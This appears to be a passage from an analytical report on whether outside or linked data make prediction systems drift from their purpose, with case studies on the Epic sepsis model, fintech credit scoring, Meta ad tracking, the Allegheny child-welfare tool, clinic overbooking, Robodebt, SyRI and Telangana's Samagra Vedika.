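A fall of that size is odd, because a model that can give useless data a weight of zero shouldn't do much worse with them, at least on the patients used to fit it. The methods section doesn't explain exactly how the researchers combined the social data with the score. It is safer to conclude that the data did not help than that they did harm. The social data described neighbourhoods, and facts about each patient's own life might have worked better. Obuobi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis with the opposite result, in which models that included social factors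 identified twice as many avoidable readmissions as purely clinical ones. However, it appears to compare different models, which may have differed in other ways too.

One result of the Chicago study suggests what a shift could look like. For unmarried men with low incomes, the version with social data gave lower scores than the clinical version, and these men returned to the hospital less often. The paper suggests that unmarried men may be less likely to see a doctor. If so, the social data lowered the scores of men who were no healthier than others but didn't see a doctor, and a hospital that used the scores to plan follow-up care would tend to pass over them. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers had no separate measure of how these men fared.

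In *Precision Health–Enabled Machine Learning to Identify Need for Wraparound Social Services*, Kasthurirathne, Grannis and colleagues (2020) reported a similar null result in Indianapolis. They used the records of 72,484 adults to predict referrals to mental health services, dietitians, social workers and other support. They trained each model with and without data on the patient's neighbourhood, which came from the census, the county health department and community surveys. The neighbourhood data made no significant difference to any of the four predictions, even after they increased the number of measures from 48 to 60 and switched from postal districts to smaller areas.

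They suggest that their patients, mostly poor city residents, lived in conditions too similar for neighbourhood data to tell them apart. Obuobi and colleagues checked this explanation in Chicago, where 63% of patients came from areas of extreme poverty. They drew a sample with a more even mix of neighbourhoods, but the social data still did not help.

More information about the patients themselves seems to have been more useful in Indianapolis. After the researchers added medicines, insurance, alcohol problems and social risks noted in diagnosis codes, the AUC for social work referrals rose from 0.876 to 0.937. But they changed the algorithm at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the data. The label is also doubtful, because Kasthurirathne and colleagues assumed that every patient with a referral had needed one, and the models treated everyone else as having no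 need. Some of those other patients may have had needs that no doctor asked about.

*Including Social and Behavioral Determinants in Predictive Models*, a 2020 viewpoint article by Tan, Hatef and colleagues, reports that published models with social data had so far predicted costs and use of care no better than clinical models, or only slightly better. In one study of referrals for social needs, adding social data raised the share of referred patients the model identified by 0.1 percentage points, but lowered the share of non-referred patients it correctly ruled out by 1.9 points. Companies that sell such models advertise better results, but outsiders cannot check them. Tan and colleagues mention a vendor that reported how well its score worked for people in the highest and lowest tenths of scores, but not for the 80% in between.

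The answer to the test's second question is no for these null results, so they don't demonstrate objective creep. They do weaken the case against data boundaries in this setting, since a hospital that didn't use such data would have lost little or no accuracy. But a model can select different people even when its AUC stays the same. Obermeyer's three models scored within a few points of each other on avoidable costs and still chose very different groups of patients.

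### Website traces and shopping habits in credit scores

Outside data have produced much clearer gains in lending. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop. The shop sends goods first and asks for payment within 14 days, so each sale on invoice is a small loan. It had a credit bureau score for most customers, as well as ten facts that any website can collect. These included the customer's device, email provider and time of purchase, whether they arrived through an advert, and whether they typed in lower case.

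For customers with a bureau score, that score alone had an AUC of 0.683. The website traces alone had an AUC of 0.696, and the two together had 0.736. When the model was tested on customers whose data was not used to train it, adding the traces raised the AUC from 0.680 to 0.728, according to slides by Berg and colleagues. Excluding fraud cases made little difference. The gain is many times larger than the one Zhao and Cochran found with bank-account data, but their starting model was much more accurate.

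Some of the traces are probably proxies for income. Owning an iPhone is a good sign of a high income, and the gap in default rates between iPhone and Android users was as large as the gap between customers with an average bureau score and those at the 80th percentile. But as a group, the traces with no obvious link to income predicted default better than the traces with an obvious link, mainly because there were more of them.

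The shop began using the traces on 19 October 2015, and Berg and colleagues compared the six weeks before with the six weeks after. The shop already used any available bureau scores for large orders and for customers unknown to one of its credit bureaus, so the traces were the only new information for this group. The group's default rate fell from 3.62% to 2.33%. The share of customers who could pay by invoice rose slightly, from 39.0% to 40.1%.

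Customers with middling bureau scores accounted for the rise in approvals, from 85.2% to 87.7%. Approvals for customers with low scores fell from 31.6% to 27.5%. Approvals for people with no score stayed at about 10%, but defaults in that group fell by almost half, so the shop was choosing better among them. The paper suggests that such data could help the two billion adults who lack access to credit, because the traces predicted default about as well for people without a score as for people with one. The shop's own approvals support this idea much less.

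This comparison had no control group, but the researchers repeated it for every other week in their data and found the largest change in the week when the traces came in. They also made a check that bears on the third question of the test. In 17,646 cases where a customer came back later, customers whose traces had looked better than their bureau score tended to return with a higher score. This suggests the traces reflect how people handle their bills in general, not just how they pay for furniture.

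The correlations may not last. Some traces are easy to change, and Berg and colleagues point out that customers who learned about the scoring might behave differently. For example, a person who starts using capital letters to get credit is no more likely to pay.

Supermarket purchases can also predict default. Lee, Yang and Anderson (2024), in *Using Grocery Data for Credit Decisions*, matched loyalty card and credit card records for 30,089 people in an Asian country where one company owned both the supermarket and the card issuer. They trained the same algorithm with and without the shopping data and tested it on people left out of the training data. Adding the shopping data raised the AUC by 0.031 to 0.077 for people without a credit score, but by only 0.004 to 0.025 for people with one. For existing cardholders, the shopping data soon added almost nothing to the card company's own spending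 records.

People who bought cigarettes or energy drinks were more likely to miss payments, while people who bought fresh milk or vinegar dressings, or who shopped on the same day each week, were more likely to pay on time. The researchers suggest self-control and working conditions as possible reasons. Someone with several part-time jobs has less time to cook and may also find it harder to pay bills on time. The lender's prediction works equally well either way, but a customer might reasonably care whether the score reflects their character or their working hours.

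More accurate predictions can widen or narrow access to credit, depending on how the lender uses them. In the simulation by Lee and colleagues, the lender first screened applicants on standard data and then used the shopping data only to reject some of those who had passed, so nobody rejected in the first screening could gain approval. This raised profit by 1.46% per applicant without a credit score and by 0.025% per applicant with one. In a later study in Peru with similar data, the same team simulated other rules, some of which sharply raised approvals for people without a credit history.

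None of these credit studies found that the model had moved away from its purpose. The usual explanation is that default is close to what a lender wants to predict. This explanation works well for mortgages and car loans, where profit depends mostly on whether the borrower repays, but less well for credit cards. Lee and colleagues explain that card companies earn a sizeable part of their revenue from people who pay late but don't default. Their models therefore sort customers into those who always pay on time, "sloppy payers" and defaulters, as the company in the study does.

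A lender with such a model could go beyond avoiding defaulters and also look for people who will reliably pay late fees. That would be a chosen shift if the shopping data made it possible, and the AUC for default would not show it. The study does not report such a shift, and the company could find many sloppy payers from its own payment records.

### Withholding data from a live system

Most of these studies retrained models on old records. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a field experiment at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The experiment withheld off-site data from a system in use and measured how people responded. Off-site data are records of what people do on other companies' websites and apps. For instance, a shop that advertises on Facebook can put tracking code on its own site that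 sends Meta a record when someone buys.

The design, as Wernerfelt and colleagues describe it in a conference presentation, had two steps:

1. They took live campaigns that used off-site data and prevented a random set of users from seeing the adverts.
2. They switched a small part of each campaign's traffic to Meta's own data, and again prevented a random set of users from seeing the adverts.

In each step, the difference in purchases between people who could see the adverts and people who could not gives the number of customers the adverts won. Dividing the advertising spending by that number gives the cost of each extra customer.

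Wernerfelt and colleagues put the median cost at $38.16 with off-site data. The median loss in effectiveness without that data would raise it to $49.93, an increase of 31%. Small advertisers lost disproportionately. Adverts that used off-site data also won more long-term customers per dollar. An earlier draft, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta*, gave an increase of 37%, from $43.88 to $60.19, and described the sample as hundreds of thousands of advertisers.

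Meta profits from off-site data, and two of the four researchers worked there at the time, according to the disclosure in Wernerfelt and colleagues' 2024 working paper. The company could review the paper for confidential information but had no right to block it over its findings. The random assignment also makes the estimate easier to trust than a comparison of advertising before and after Apple restricted tracking on its phones, when other things may have changed too.

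This experiment comes closer than most of the others to measuring the intended outcome, at least for the advertiser. An advertising system that receives purchase records could easily learn to show adverts to people who were about to buy anyway, which would raise its reported sales without benefiting the advertiser. The experiment accounts for this by including groups who saw no adverts, since people who would have bought anyway also buy in those groups. The result is therefore evidence that off-site data helped the system serve its purpose for the typical advertiser.

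The experiment did not measure whether the people who saw the adverts were better off. Sales of products whose faults take time to appear, as in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, would count as successes here. The larger number of long-term customers is some indirect evidence against such sales, since people seldom go back to a shop that has disappointed them.

### Getting from a gain to a shift

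These comparisons can measure a gain directly, but they show a shift only if researchers also test both versions on a second outcome closer to the system's purpose. Sometimes this takes little extra work. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could use the chronic illnesses already in the hospital data, and Berg and colleagues could look up later bureau scores.

In other cases, somebody has to collect the second outcome. To find out whether the Indianapolis models had learned to predict who needs a social worker, clinicians would have to assess a random sample of patients, referred or not. They could then check which version gave higher scores to the patients in need. Tests on past referrals alone can't distinguish a model that predicts need from one that predicts which patients doctors tend to refer.

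## Independent audits of deployed systems

A model trained on records of what professionals did may learn to predict their decisions instead of what happens to the people they serve. Outsiders can test for this if they obtain a deployed system's scores and know when staff made each decision. Hospital records contain both the scores and the decision times, and researchers have used them to examine one of the most common prediction tools in American medicine.

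### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic Systems sells a model that is supposed to warn staff before sepsis sets in. The company's records software serves 54% of American patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. The model's first version, released in 2018, uses each patient's electronic record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes.

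Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, collected the scores this version produced in routine care at the University of Michigan's hospital. The data covered 77,582 stays between 2018 and 2020, and sepsis developed in 3,766 of them. For each stay, they took the highest score before a cut-off time, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. The strictest test counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, since any of these orders suggests that staff already suspected sepsis.

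| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The second row is the usual test, but it is unfair because it ignores when staff placed their orders. In 85% of sepsis cases, they placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. In a typical case, a doctor might suspect sepsis and order a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders enter the patient's record, and the score rises because the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. When the patient meets the criteria about an hour later, the test counts the high score as a successful prediction, even though the doctor learned nothing from it.

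The theorem on label bias helps to explain why such data do harm. The label is sepsis, but the intended outcome is sepsis that nobody has recognised yet. An order for antibiotics suggests that the patient has sepsis, but also that someone has already recognised it. The feature therefore correlates positively with the label and negatively with the intended outcome, which is one of the conditions for leaving a feature out.

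Accuracy fell most when Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before the blood culture (an AUC of 0.53) and least when they counted those from before fluids (0.61). This fits the explanation, since doctors may order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis. But early scores are also based on less information. At the time of the first order, the median patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. The researchers also compared patients with similar amounts of data. Scores from before treatment were still less accurate in every group, although the gap narrowed as the amount of data increased.

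They also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without records of clinicians' orders. Epic's model did slightly better on the usual test, with an AUC of 0.62 against 0.60, but worse on the strict test, with 0.47 against 0.51. One would expect this pattern if records of clinicians' actions improved performance on the measured objective and worsened it on the intended one. However, different teams built the two models from different patients' data, so the orders may not account for the whole difference.

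An AUC below 0.5 is odd because it means patients with sepsis tended to score lower than the others. Differences in the length of observation may partly explain this. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while patients without it stayed for a median of 86 hours. Patients observed for longer have more scores, so their highest score tends to be higher. The same effect probably inflates the 0.87 for whole stays, because patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours. But it would affect both models in the strict test, so it doesn't explain why Epic's did worse.

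The answer to the first question of the three-part test is no in this case. The orders come from the same hospital and sector as the prediction, and nobody retrained Epic's model without them. The case is still the clearest demonstration in a working system of how an informative record can divert a model from its purpose. It also suggests that a ban on data from other sectors would miss some of the risk.

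Epic replied in Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals with different workflows had published good results with the same model. It cited a 44% reduction in the odds of dying from sepsis, and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner without increasing overall use. These are better measures of success than an AUC, and an alert might speed up treatment even if a doctor already suspects sepsis. But these results depend on the whole workflow, including who receives the alert, and they don't show that the model finds cases before doctors do. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* also gives the model a pooled AUC of only 0.65 from three outside studies, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own.

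Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own patients. In February 2025 the company told a group of outside researchers that its own tests had produced AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. The group's study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), then evaluated this version on 227,091 visits in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before the first sign that staff had recognised sepsis. At Michigan, the first version had scored 0.47 on the strict test and the second scored 0.80, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. The first version, running silently on the same visits, did worse than the second at every site.

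In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group. Staff did not see the scores, so alerts could not have changed what doctors did and made the predictions come true. Across 198,494 visits, the AUC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used to train the model. It stayed about the same when they counted only scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but fell to 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate test. The model may therefore still depend somewhat on doctors' suspicions, at least those that lead them to order lactate tests.

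Wong and colleagues say that one likely cause of the first version's poor results was its use of antibiotics as a predictor, and that the second version addressed earlier concerns about method. Dutta and colleagues still list medication and procedures among the second version's inputs. So Epic seems to have greatly reduced the problem without removing every record of what clinicians do.

Both studies also have a weakness in how they label sepsis. Their main definition counts a patient as having a suspected infection only after staff take a culture and give antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out patients whose sepsis was never treated, and those are the patients an early warning would help most. The second version gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, which excluded 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. False alarms also remain common. Staff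 would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Since 2016, call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. State law requires an investigation of abuse or severe neglect, so the score plays no part in those cases. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), the developers, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, wanted these decisions to depend on the risk of future harm to the child rather than on whether a report met the current definition of maltreatment.

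The county has no complete record of future harm, so the model predicts whether the county will place the child in foster care within two years. Its inputs have varied between versions but have included past reports, birth records, jail and juvenile probation records, public benefits, and the use of mental health and addiction services. Most of these records exist for reasons unrelated to child protection. The linked databases that governments search for benefit fraud also contain records kept for other purposes.

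Each child gets a score from 1 to 20, but the call worker sees only the highest score in the household or a single label for the family. If any score is 18 or more and a child in the report is under 16, an investigation follows unless a supervisor decides otherwise.

The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, asked the county for its data. As the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* explains, it received anonymised reports from 2010 to 2014 with about 800 variables, the weights of several versions of the model, and three months of live data from 2021. Its researchers then retrained the version in use in 2021 without certain groups of inputs:

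- juvenile probation records
- behavioural health records, which cover mental health and addiction
- "ever in" variables, which mark people who have ever been in the county jail or juvenile probation, or eligible for certain public benefits

Removing any one of these groups, or all three, lowered the AUC by less than 0.01. Removing the probation data lowered it from 0.739 to 0.737, so the model ranked about two fewer pairs correctly in every thousand.

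Removing the probation data would have mattered more for families, since it would have cut the share of households with a probation history that the tool labelled high risk by over 10%. Such a history appeared in 27% of reports about Black households and 9% of reports about other households. The researchers also found pairs of people whose inputs were identical except for whether the alleged perpetrator had used the county's behavioural health services. A record of treatment raised the score by up to three points. Someone who paid for private treatment would probably have no such record.

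The arrest example from the theory applies here. Suppose two families treat their children equally well, but one relies on public services and the other doesn't. County staff see more of the first family and have more chances to report a problem. If that makes removal more likely, a model trained on removals will learn to treat contact with the county as a sign of danger to the child. The score can also affect the outcome it is meant to predict, because a high score leads to an investigation, which can lead to removal.

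The ACLU's audit did not establish that this happens. The ACLU had no separate measure of harm to compare with the scores, so it could not tell whether a jail or treatment record indicates real danger or only closer scrutiny. On the three-part test, the system used outside data, the data improved the measured objective only slightly, and a shift in the objective was not shown. The audit did establish that the county could have given up these three sets of records with almost no loss of performance on its chosen measure. The ACLU did not test a model without any outside data, so the total contribution of such data is unknown.

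When the audit's researchers applied the county's household labels to the old reports, 33% of Black households were labeled high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Much of the difference arises because the label depends mainly on the highest-scoring child. In the ACLU's hypothetical example, the alleged victim is a five-year-old with a score of 5, but the family is labeled high risk because a 15-year-old in the household has a score of 18. Presenting the scores differently would change this without changing the data.

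The county's main argument is that workers would otherwise have to decide with poor information. In *Child welfare and AI debate mirrors criminal system's struggle*, from the National Criminal Justice Association (NCJA), Erin Dalton, the director of the county's Department of Human Services, says that workers should not have to make 14,000 to 16,000 of these decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". This argument has some force, because call workers already had access to the outside data and would keep it if the data were removed from the model. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes hundreds of facts about each family that workers could look up but could hardly use systematically.

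*Better Together* (2025), a field experiment with a related tool elsewhere, describes removal as an outcome that implies a high risk of maltreatment. That tool's developers report that most of its predictive power comes from a family's past involvement with child protection services, which agrees with the ACLU's result for Allegheny. If these tools do track official attention more than harm, the agency's own files may therefore be the main reason, and limiting outside data would do little to fix the problem.

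Allegheny County commissioned an ethical review of the tool and outside evaluations of its introduction and effects. One evaluation, from 2018, gives the county's aim as making decisions "based on as much information as possible", which the ACLU disputes. The ACLU asked the county twice in early 2023 to comment on its findings and had received no answer when it published them. The ACLU also cites research by Cheng and colleagues, who found that call workers' judgement led to smaller racial disparities in investigations than strictly following the score would have. Call workers in Allegheny therefore corrected the scores to some extent, whereas the doctors in Obermeyer's audit of care management hardly did.

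### Missed appointments and overbooking

Many clinics book two patients into the same slot because they expect some not to come. Scheduling software can do this more precisely by predicting which patients will miss their appointments. It then searches for the schedule that minimizes a weighted sum of patients' waiting time, doctors' idle time and overtime.

When patients are unlikely to attend, the lowest-cost schedule puts them in a shared appointment slot or the slot just after it. If they all turn up, they wait. Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed more appointments than others. The standard scheduling method made Black patients wait about 30% longer. The data covered about 40,000 appointments at an East Coast clinic, according to Jercich's news report, *Study*.

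A later article, *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022), compared the standard method with four alternatives. One of them drops the social and economic features that correlate with race, such as postcode, marital status and employment.

| Scheduling method | Loss of schedule quality | Extra waiting for Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with social and economic features | None (the benchmark) | About 30% |
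| Standard, without those features | 4% | 10% |
| No individual predictions | 14% | None |
| All features, minimising waits for the racial group expected to wait longest | 1% | Not significant |
| All features, minimising waits for the individuals expected to wait longest | 4% | 8% |

Individual predictions improved the schedules by 14%, with four points of that coming from the social and economic features. Those features also seem to account for about two thirds of the racial gap in waiting times. The rest remained because a patient's past attendance also correlates with race. If a patient missed earlier appointments because the bus was unreliable, the attendance record reflects the bus service even if the model isn't given an address.

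These features count only loosely as outside data, since they probably come from the clinic's own registration forms, although clinics don't normally ask about employment to decide how long someone should wait. The measured objective improved, but there was no sign of a shift in the prediction, because the model predicts whether patients will come, which is what the clinic wants to know. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the predictions are accurate. The harm comes from the next step, where the software minimises total cost regardless of who bears it. Calling this objective creep would require arguing that the clinic's purpose includes equal access to care.

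Removing the features made schedules worse and left a third of the gap in place. Changing what the software minimised produced better schedules and a smaller gap than removing the features did, but it required the clinic to use patients' race, which a strict data boundary would probably forbid. The version that ignored race, shown in the last row of the table, was no more efficient than removing the features and only slightly fairer.

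This evidence is weaker than an audit of a live system because Samorani and colleagues applied a standard method to simulated data and a real clinic's records, and did not observe patients in a waiting room. But clinics do use such models. *Development of an evidence-based model for predicting patient, provider, and appointment factors* describes one at a rural American health system, trained on 1,260,083 appointments with data that included postcodes and insurance. Every weekday it scores the appointments for the next two weeks, and the scores lead to recommendations to overbook up to two slots per provider per day.

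Long waits could eventually distort the label as well. Shanklin and colleagues warn that patients who have bad experiences may find care harder to get or less worth seeking. If some of them miss more appointments as a result, the scheduling system will use their records to give them even worse slots. The study did not measure this effect, which would develop too slowly for a comparison of schedules to detect.

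### The Chicago length-of-stay model

In a frequently told example, postcode data skewed a model at the University of Chicago's hospitals. According to an article reposted by The Living Library, data scientists there began building a model at the end of 2017 to predict how long patients would stay, so that managers could prioritise those nearly ready to leave and prevent unnecessary delays. The team started with clinical data from the previous three years. When they added other information about patients, postcode was one of the best predictors.

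*Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) describes the danger. A hospital has only a few case managers, who arrange services such as transport and home care, and it assigns them to the patients who a model predicts will leave soonest. If people from poor or mainly Black neighbourhoods tend to stay longer, the case managers will go to patients from richer, mainly white ones. Patients with nobody at home to look after them might need a case manager more, but they would move down the list.

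Rajkomar and colleagues present this as a thought experiment about an imagined hospital. They do not name Chicago or give figures for accuracy or for who would have received help. It is unclear whether the Chicago hospitals ever used their model, so the case is not evidence that real patients were harmed. On the three-part test, postcode is the outside information, since it describes neighbourhoods, and it reportedly improved the predictions. The shift is a plausible inference, but nobody has measured it.

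Even a perfect prediction of length of stay would be a poor way to assign case managers. A patient who will leave tomorrow gains little from their help, while one who is stuck in hospital because their home lacks a wheelchair ramp could leave several days sooner. The hospital would need to predict how much a case manager would shorten each stay. Leaving out the postcode would make the allocation less dependent on neighbourhood, but patients with short predicted stays would still get priority over those whose stays a case manager could shorten.

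## Inquiries and investigations into linked government data

Researchers could audit hospital software and the Allegheny tool because they had the systems' scores. Governments that link records across departments seldom release such scores, so most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from official inquiries, lawsuits and journalists. Investigators can obtain memos, emails and sworn testimony, which show what officials wanted, how they made decisions and whom those decisions hurt. But they almost never run a system with and without the linked data, so they usually can't answer the second question of the three-part test, whether the outside data improved the measured objective.

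Several of these systems also apply fixed rules and don't learn from examples. Their objectives therefore change only when somebody chooses a different rule or target.

### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits fortnightly, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned that fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services looked for overpayments by taking a person's annual income from tax records, dividing it into equal fortnightly amounts and comparing these with the earnings the person had reported while on benefits. If the averaged amounts were higher and the person could not disprove them, the department demanded money back. The scheme, which Australians came to call Robodebt, used a fixed rule and no learned model.

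A simplified example shows how this creates a false debt. Suppose the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above A$150. Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and claims nothing. They then lose the job, claim the benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly report no earnings. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

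| | Actual | Under averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$550 | A$125 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,150 | A$1,625 |
| Benefit paid | A$7,150 | A$7,150 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,525 |

Averaging can also overstate what a person was due. Someone who drew the benefit all year, earning nothing in half the fortnights and A$1,000 in each of the others, would be due A$8,775. Averaging gives A$9,750, which wrongly suggests that the government underpaid them.

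Income averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed departmental data for the official inquiry, found that almost nobody on income support had steady earnings, according to ANU Reporter. He had warned about averaging in 2017 and thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that". In The Conversation, he writes that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Averaging makes a student who works full time over the summer and studies for the rest of the year look like someone with a regular job.

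The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on how to calculate income. It also traced how savings became the goal. The Minister for Social Services put the scheme forward as a budget measure in 2015, so the government was counting on the money before the department had raised the debts. Departmental lawyers had already advised that averaging would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet left this out. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the preface to the Commission's report, in which Commissioner Catherine Holmes describes public servants who went to great lengths to "oblige ministers on a quest for savings". In a passage quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), she contrasts accepting that many citizens will need support at some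 point in their lives with treating recipients as "an entry on the debit side of the Budget", an attitude she thought Robodebt exemplified.

Once the scheme was judged by its savings, a false debt counted as much as a real one, and any check that exposed false debts made the scheme look less successful. That may help explain why officials ignored so many warnings. Community Legal Centres Australia notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the scheme continued even though members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging. The department did not appeal these decisions, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so each one helped only the person who brought the case. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

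In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income. By then, it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Some of those people had probably been overpaid, so the total does not measure the error in the calculations. The government could not tell from averaged income who had been overpaid or by how much.

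The department behind Robodebt had already matched tax records with benefit claims for years, although the scheme is often described as the result of giving a welfare agency tax data. Before 2015, staff generally treated a mismatch as a reason to make enquiries, for example by asking the employer for payslips. The new scheme left that work to recipients, some of whom had to find payslips that were several years old. The number of debts rose because the department automated the process and dropped the staff enquiries, and the commission did not separate out any effect of the data themselves.

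For Robodebt, the answer to the first question is clearly yes, because the system used outside data. The answer to the third is also clearly yes, because the department moved from paying people correctly to raising debts. On the second, debts certainly rose, but new data were not the main reason, so a ban on new data sources would not have stopped Robodebt. A rule limiting what a tax record can prove might have stopped it. Social security law already contained such a rule, since it required income for each fortnight, but officials went ahead even though they knew of the problem.

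Establishing who knew what about Robodebt took a royal commission with a budget of about A$30 million, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The government handed over more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses gave evidence. Few suspected cases of objective creep will be investigated this thoroughly.

### SyRI

Dutch agencies used Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Participants in a SyRI project could include municipalities, the tax administration, the agencies for unemployment benefits and state pensions, the labour inspectorate and the immigration service. The law allowed them to pool 17 categories of data, including data on work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and health insurance.

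In each project, a central bureau replaced people's names with codes, linked the files and ran them through a risk model. It then decoded the records the model flagged and sent them to the labour inspectorate for a second analysis. The end product was a risk report, which meant that a person was worth investigating but did not by itself establish fraud or stop anyone's benefits.

In February 2020, The Hague District Court struck down the legislation behind SyRI in a case brought by privacy groups and others. Its judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), is based on Article 8 of the convention, which protects private and family life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that governments may use new technology for it. But they found that the legislation did not fairly balance that aim against the intrusion into people's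 lives, as Article 8 requires, mainly because nobody outside the government could check how SyRI worked. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators. People did not learn that a project had processed their data, even if it had flagged them, so they had no practical way to defend themselves. The judges also noted that the law permitted the use of such a wide range of data that it needed strong safeguards on purpose limitation and on collecting no more than necessary, which it lacked.

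The secrecy also makes it impossible to say whether SyRI was a learned model. The government told the court that the system only compared existing records and did not learn from data. The judges replied that they could not verify this, and that the legislation allowed more advanced methods. The government defended the secrecy by arguing that people who knew the indicators could change their behaviour to avoid detection. This is a reasonable concern in fraud detection, but it doesn't explain why an independent expert could not have examined the model in confidence.

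Several SyRI projects took place in what officials called problem neighbourhoods. A commentary by OpenGlobalRights describes the judgment as a victory for the residents of the poor and marginalised areas targeted. The judges said that using SyRI in such areas risked linking people to fraud on the basis of low income or an immigrant background. They found only a risk because they had no scores to check for discrimination, so citing SyRI as a proven case of biased scoring goes further than the court did.

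Only the first of the test's three questions has an answer, which is yes. The court did not establish how many fraudsters SyRI found, whether it would have found fewer with less data, or whether it had drifted from finding fraud to finding poverty. According to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued, pressure from the lawsuit had already led Rotterdam and some other cities to stop using SyRI in 2019, before the ruling. The government did not appeal, so the ruling is final.

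### Samagra Vedika

The Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to decide who qualifies for welfare, including the ration cards that entitle poor households to subsidised food. The system gathers each person's records, such as vehicle registrations, from several departments. State police originally used it to identify criminals, according to an investigation by The Reporters' Collective published by the Pulitzer Center, so its use for welfare is a case of function creep.

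The hard part is working out which records belong to the same person when the databases share no identity number. Software merges records whose names, addresses and other details are similar enough, using either fixed rules or a model trained on examples of correct matches. Amnesty International (2024) examined this technique after the investigation appeared. Samagra Vedika's eligibility rules are fixed. For instance, owning a car counts against a household. It is less clear how the system matches records, and Posidex Technologies, which runs it for the state, did not answer questions from The Reporters' Collective.

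The investigation describes a widow named Bee, whose late husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw. The software matched him with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car, and the authorities refused her subsidised food. If a state checked five million households and the software wrongly merged records for 1% of them, 50,000 households could lose their subsidised food.

Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. The state at first said that all of these people were fraudulent claimants and that removing them had saved large sums. In April 2022, the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to verify the cancelled cards in person, The News Minute reported. The judges noted that the state had applied 17 parameters before cancelling the cards and asked its top official to explain how it had applied them.

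The recheck produced an error rate, which few of these cases have. By July 2022, the state had reviewed 205,734 requests from people whose cards had been cancelled and found that 15,471 of them, or 7.5%, were eligible after all. If the same rate applied to every cancelled card, about 140,000 households would have lost their food rations by mistake. That estimate may be too high, because people who asked for a review were probably more likely than others to be eligible. But some eligible families may never have heard about the review, and the state was judging its own decisions, both of which could make the estimate too low. The figures also partly support the state, since by its own count more than nine in ten of the people it rechecked did not qualify.

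The software may not have caused all of these mistakes. *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (The South First, 2024) dates the technology's use on ration cards to 2016, two years after the count of cancellations begins. Officials also accepted the system's matches when they could have sent someone to look at the house.

The state clearly used outside data. If it had a measured objective, it was the number of claimants removed and the money saved. The linked records presumably raised both, but nobody has published a comparison with an earlier method. The third question is harder to answer because wrong matches alone don't amount to a shift in objective. If officials had counted wrongful cancellations as failures, the merged records would have been a poor way to pursue the right objective. But the state counted them as savings until a court made it review them. That resembles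 Robodebt, but no inquiry has published the internal documents that would show what Telangana's officials were trying to achieve.

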